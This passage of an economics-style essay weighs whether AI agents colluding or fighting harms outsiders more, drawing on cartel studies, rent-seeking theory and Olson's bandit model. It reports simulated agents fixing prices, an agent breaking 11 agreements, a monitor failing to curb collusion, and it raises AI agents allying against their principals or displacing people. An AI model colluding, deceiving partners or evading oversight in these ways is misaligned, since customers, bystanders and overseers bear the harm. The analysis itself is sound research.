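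The most obvious restriction is to stop rival agents from communicating. That would make explicit price-fixing harder, but it could also remove a way to end fights. The agents in Anthropic's codebase experiment reached truces by leaving each other notes, and fewer of Chupilkin's war games ended in an attack when agents could send messages.

A ban on communication might also do little to lower prices for customers, because many simulated sellers reached high prices without a private channel. If rivals can coordinate through public prices but need messages to settle a dispute, the ban would hinder truces more than it hinders collusion.

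Monitoring the messages would preserve more of the benefit, but the overseer in Agrawal and colleagues' auction made almost no difference once sellers were under pressure to raise their margins. Authorities could also let rival agents discuss sabotage or a lawsuit but not prices or customers, and could require a human to approve any settlement.

Such rules would not solve what Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem, which is how to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation. Suppose two firms' agents settle a patent dispute by agreeing that one firm will stay out of the other's market. The settlement saves both firms legal costs but also divides the market between them. Even an authority that read every message would have to decide whether customers are better off with the settlement or the lawsuit.

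## Which outcome is worse for the people left out?

Whether customers are better off with a settlement or a lawsuit depends on how the rivals would otherwise fight. In the two-seller market, the agents fight by offering better terms, so a price war leaves customers with 1,000 more than a cartel does. In the contest over a prize of 1,000, the agents spend a total of 500 on fighting, some of which may hurt bystanders.

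Let *h* be the harm to outsiders from each unit that the agents spend on fighting. The table shows outsiders' losses relative to a baseline in which they pay cost price and nobody fights.

| What the agents compete for | Outsiders lose if the agents fight | Outsiders lose if the agents cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, by cutting prices | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 that outsiders own | 1,000 + 500*h* | 1,000 |
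| 1,000 that outsiders never owned | 500*h* | 0 |

An example of the second row is two agents lobbying for a taxpayer-funded subsidy. An example of the third is two firms suing each other over a patent that will cost users the same whichever firm owns it.

Collusion is worse in the first row, and fighting is worse in the other two if *h* is above zero. But if *h* is 0.1, the patent suit costs outsiders 50, a twentieth of what the cartel takes from its customers. The suit would do as much damage as the cartel only if *h* reached 2. The value of *h* could also be negative if the rivals compete by doing useful research.

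In the first row, customers are the only outsiders. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives examples in which price competition hurts other people. Firms might use AI to find cheaper pesticides whose harms are hard to trace to them, or treat workers worse because shoppers can now compare prices so easily. The row also holds only if both sellers survive. If the price war ruins one of them, the other can charge 20 in every later round, and customers lose as much each time as they would to a cartel.

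### What cartels have cost customers

The two-seller cartel doubles the price, which is more than most real cartels achieve. *Cartel overcharges*, a survey of more than 700 economic studies and court decisions, collects 2,041 estimates of how much cartels overcharged, with a median of 23 percent. In the two-seller market, an overcharge of that size would raise the price from 10 to 12.30 and cost customers 230 a round.

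The average overcharge is much higher, at least 49 percent, because some cartels overcharged enormously. Six percent of cartel episodes had no overcharge. Connor and Lande (2018) report averages and medians of 15 to 36 percent across several sources and periods, with most between 20 and 30 percent. Correcting for bias in the data can lower the average and the median to about 16 percent.

All these figures come from known human cartels. Pricing agents have produced similar numbers in simulations. In the runs by Fish and colleagues, GPT-5.2's average price was about 22 percent above the competitive level. The similarity is weak evidence about real markets, though, because the simulation's demand formula puts the monopoly price only 31 percent above the competitive one.

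*h* is harder to estimate. Researchers can estimate an overcharge by comparing a cartel's prices with those before it formed or after it ended, but a lawsuit, a lobbying campaign and a cyberattack hurt different people in different ways. The experiments described earlier don't provide an estimate either. Anthropic's experiment with agents fighting over a codebase included no outsiders, and Drinkall's crisis simulations scored civilian casualties on a scale that nobody can convert into an overcharge.

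The nearest thing to a figure for bystanders' losses comes from an essay by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, on the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Escalating interactions between trading programs contributed to the crash, which the essay says cost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. But that was a fall in share values, and most of it reversed the same day, so it doesn't measure what bystanders lost.

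### Money spent on winning and on resisting

Most economists in the 1950s regarded monopoly as a serious problem, but those who tried to measure its harm to society as a whole found little. When a monopolist raises its price, most of what customers lose goes to the monopolist. These economists counted that part as a transfer, and counted only the loss to customers who stopped buying as waste. Suppose a price rises from 10 to 12 and 10 of 100 customers stop buying. The other 90 pay an extra 180 in total, which the seller receives. The 10 who leave lose between 0 and 2 each, or about 10 in total, which nobody gains. Two early estimates put the yearly waste from monopoly in the United States at 0.01 and 0.07 percent of national output.

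Gordon Tullock, the economist behind the contest model, argued in 1967 that these estimates left out the cost of obtaining the monopoly. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) gives the example of a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 by driving out its rivals, and would be willing to spend $99 to do so. Its accounts would then show a profit of $1, and an economist who looked only at profits would conclude that the monopoly hardly mattered. Economists now call such spending rent-seeking when it aims to win a special privilege, such as a tariff or an import license.

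Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, assumes that firms compete for a monopoly until they have spent its whole expected value, so the entire transfer is wasted. On that assumption, he calculates that regulation of American airlines, which had raised fares by about 66 percent, wasted roughly a fifth of the industry's revenue. Only a third of that waste came from passengers whom the higher fares drove away. Posner calls his estimates crude, and his assumption is strong, since in the contest for 1,000, two agents use up half the prize and ten use up 90 percent.

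Posner's point makes waste, usually an argument against escalation, an argument against cartels as well. Firms may use up a cartel's profits by fighting for a place in it or lobbying to keep newcomers out. Customers then pay the high price, but the sellers don't end up much richer.

The principals bear most of this waste, so the table counts only the 500*h* as a cost to outsiders. But outsiders also pay to protect themselves. Tullock compares monopoly to theft, where thieves spend money on stealing and potential victims spend money on preventing it. Similarly, a customer might hire a lawyer to challenge a cartel, and a bystander might buy better security during a cyber conflict.

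### When the agents are divided

The second row of the table may understate what outsiders gain from rivalry, because it assumes that agents fighting each other can take as much as agents acting together. Suppose the outsiders can protect 400 of their 1,000 while the agents fight, perhaps because one agent needs their help against the other. The prize is then 600, so by the contest formula the agents spend 300 fighting over it. Outsiders lose 600 + 300*h*, which is less than 1,000 as long as *h* is below about 1.33.

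History offers some support for this. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, argues that leaders who overthrow a dictator would like to take his place, and that democracy emerges when none is strong enough. After the English civil wars of the seventeenth century, no faction could defeat all the others, so the best each could do was agree to a Parliament that included them all, with an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights to protect them from each other. People outside those factions later used their dealings with voters to win the vote for themselves.

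The civil wars were costly, and the benefits came from the settlement that followed them, which weakens the example as a case for conflict. Olson adds that a balance of power can also produce small dictatorships if each leader can hold a separate territory. Agents that divide a market so that each has captive customers would be in much the same position as those leaders.

Outsiders can also lose leverage because they are divided. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) model a ruler who can pay one group of subjects to abandon another that rebels. Each group expects the other to take the money, so neither rebels and the ruler exploits both. A united group of agents might similarly buy off the few large customers who could afford to challenge it.

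*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls for research on making AI systems better at cooperating, but accepts that such skills can harm people the cooperators exclude. Reputation systems on the dark web, for example, help criminals trust each other. The paper still proposes that large, widely shared improvements in cooperation tend to do more good than harm. One reason it gives is that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to others is a side effect that will often be smaller. Another is that improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train hard end up about as evenly matched as before.

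The two-seller market is a counterexample to the first reason, because the sellers gain 1,000 and the customers lose exactly 1,000. The proposal allows for cases like this by requiring that the improvement be widely shared. If every customer also had a capable agent, the customers might organize a boycott or bring in a new seller. But everyone in Anthropic's Project Deal had an agent, and people with the weaker model still got worse prices. Giving outsiders their own agents may therefore protect them only if those agents are about as good as the sellers'.

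### One bandit or several

Olson also makes the best-known argument that outsiders can prefer a united power to a divided one. In 1920s China, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, yet most people there seem to have preferred him to the bandits he drove away. Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything because the next bandit will take whatever is left, and people who expect to lose everything stop producing. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out collects more in the long run by taking only part of what people produce and protecting them as they work.

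Suppose outsiders would produce 1,000 if nobody took anything, and 10 less for every percentage point taken from them. A single secure ruler takes 50 percent, because at any higher rate production would shrink so much that the ruler would get less. If two agents can each take a share of everything and choose their rates separately, each takes a third, because each ignores how raising its own rate shrinks what its rival collects.

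| Who takes | Share taken | Outsiders produce | The takers get | Outsiders keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| One ruler, or two agents acting as one | 1/2 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Two agents choosing separately | 2/3 | 333 | 222 | 111 |
| Roving bandits | Everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here collusion between the two agents helps the outsiders, who keep 250 instead of 111. In the market it hurt them, because customers there could choose the cheaper seller when the agents competed. People who face two bandits at once can't choose between them, and both take from them. An agent that gains by fraud, patent threats or lobbying for subsidies is more like the bandit than the seller.

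This argument depends on the ruler expecting a long reign. Olson points out that a ruler who cares only about the next year will seize any asset worth more than a year's taxes on it. Suppose a factory is worth 1,000 and yields 100 a year in tax. Ignoring discounting, a ruler gains more by taxing the factory than by seizing it only if they expect to rule for more than 10 years. No court can enforce a ruler's promise not to seize it. An unstable cartel would therefore be a poor substitute for a secure ruler. In Vending-Bench Arena, where Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in six games, each agent had good reason to take what it could before the next agreement collapsed.

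Olson also assumes that the ruler seeks profit. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits but did not behave like profit-maximizers. That objection applies less to agents told only to gather resources, since they resemble Olson's ruler more closely than most dictators do.

### If agents stopped needing people

The ruler holds back only because it profits from what its subjects produce. Today's agents are in that position, since their principals earn money from human customers and depend on human workers. If agents could one day produce everything their principals wanted, and sell it to each other, that reason to hold back would weaken or disappear.

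The ruler's reason to keep outsiders could disappear well before they became useless. In the example, outsiders produce 500, but the ruler gets only 250 of that and gives no weight to the rest. If it could use their land and energy to run machines instead, it would gain by evicting them as soon as the machines earned it more than 250.

Agents that had no use for people might leave them alone. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to capture slaves, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. Whether agents left people alone would then depend on whether they wanted the resources people use, which include a great deal of land and energy.

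Division among the agents would also offer less protection in such a world. An agent that doesn't need workers or customers has less reason to bid for people's support, unless they control something else it needs, such as votes, legal authority or physical access to its hardware. This extrapolates from Olson's logic, and nobody has tested it on AI systems. It suggests that outsiders should be careful about accepting a united power because they expect it to look after them, since the arrangement might continue after that power no longer has a reason to do so.

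### Damage that can and can't be undone

A cartel's ordinary damage builds up slowly. At a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1,000 in every round adds up to 10,000. In a single round of fighting over a prize they never owned, outsiders lose 500*h*, so *h* would have to be 20 for the fight to be as bad. But courts can order a cartel to repay its customers, and prices can fall again once it ends, while people who die because a cyberattack shut down their hospital can't be compensated.

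Customers can be repaid only if somebody notices the cartel. They see a price without knowing what it would have been under competition, and each of the 100 customers in the example loses only 10, which is too little to justify a lawsuit. Olson makes the same point about dictators, who can survive for decades because each subject would bear the full risk of rebelling and get only a tiny share of the benefit. A fight that knocks out a payment system is much easier to notice, even if it takes time to prove who started it, so the authorities are likely to step in sooner. Quieter fights, such as rival lobbying campaigns, can go on as long as cartels do.

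When the stakes are large enough, even a small chance of disaster can outweigh everything else. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 is an average loss of 1,000 for outsiders, as much as they lose in a round of the cartel. Escalation between military or cyber agents might carry this kind of risk, though a price cartel among booksellers does not. SIPRI describes how one state's agent could learn that more aggressive attacks get through, while the other's learns that striking back works better than passive defence, and the two could drive each other into attacks with physical consequences.

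AI Impacts describes the argument that this kind of rivalry could threaten humanity's survival, and gives two replies. The first is that no known case has turned out that badly, though this is only mildly reassuring because nobody would have survived to record one that had. The second is that AI might also calm some rivalries. For instance, it might show each side where it stands in an arms race, and rivals have less reason to race once they know who will win.

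Collusion could also end in disaster. If AIs allied against their principals, as Yudkowsky expects, they could take control from people altogether, and no court could then order repayment. No one has measured how likely collusion or escalation is to end in disaster. An authority deciding which risk to accept would have to consider what the agents control. It could tolerate considerable rivalry between agents that set prices, but it would have more reason to permit a truce between agents that can shut down a power grid, provided people could still inspect and revoke its terms.
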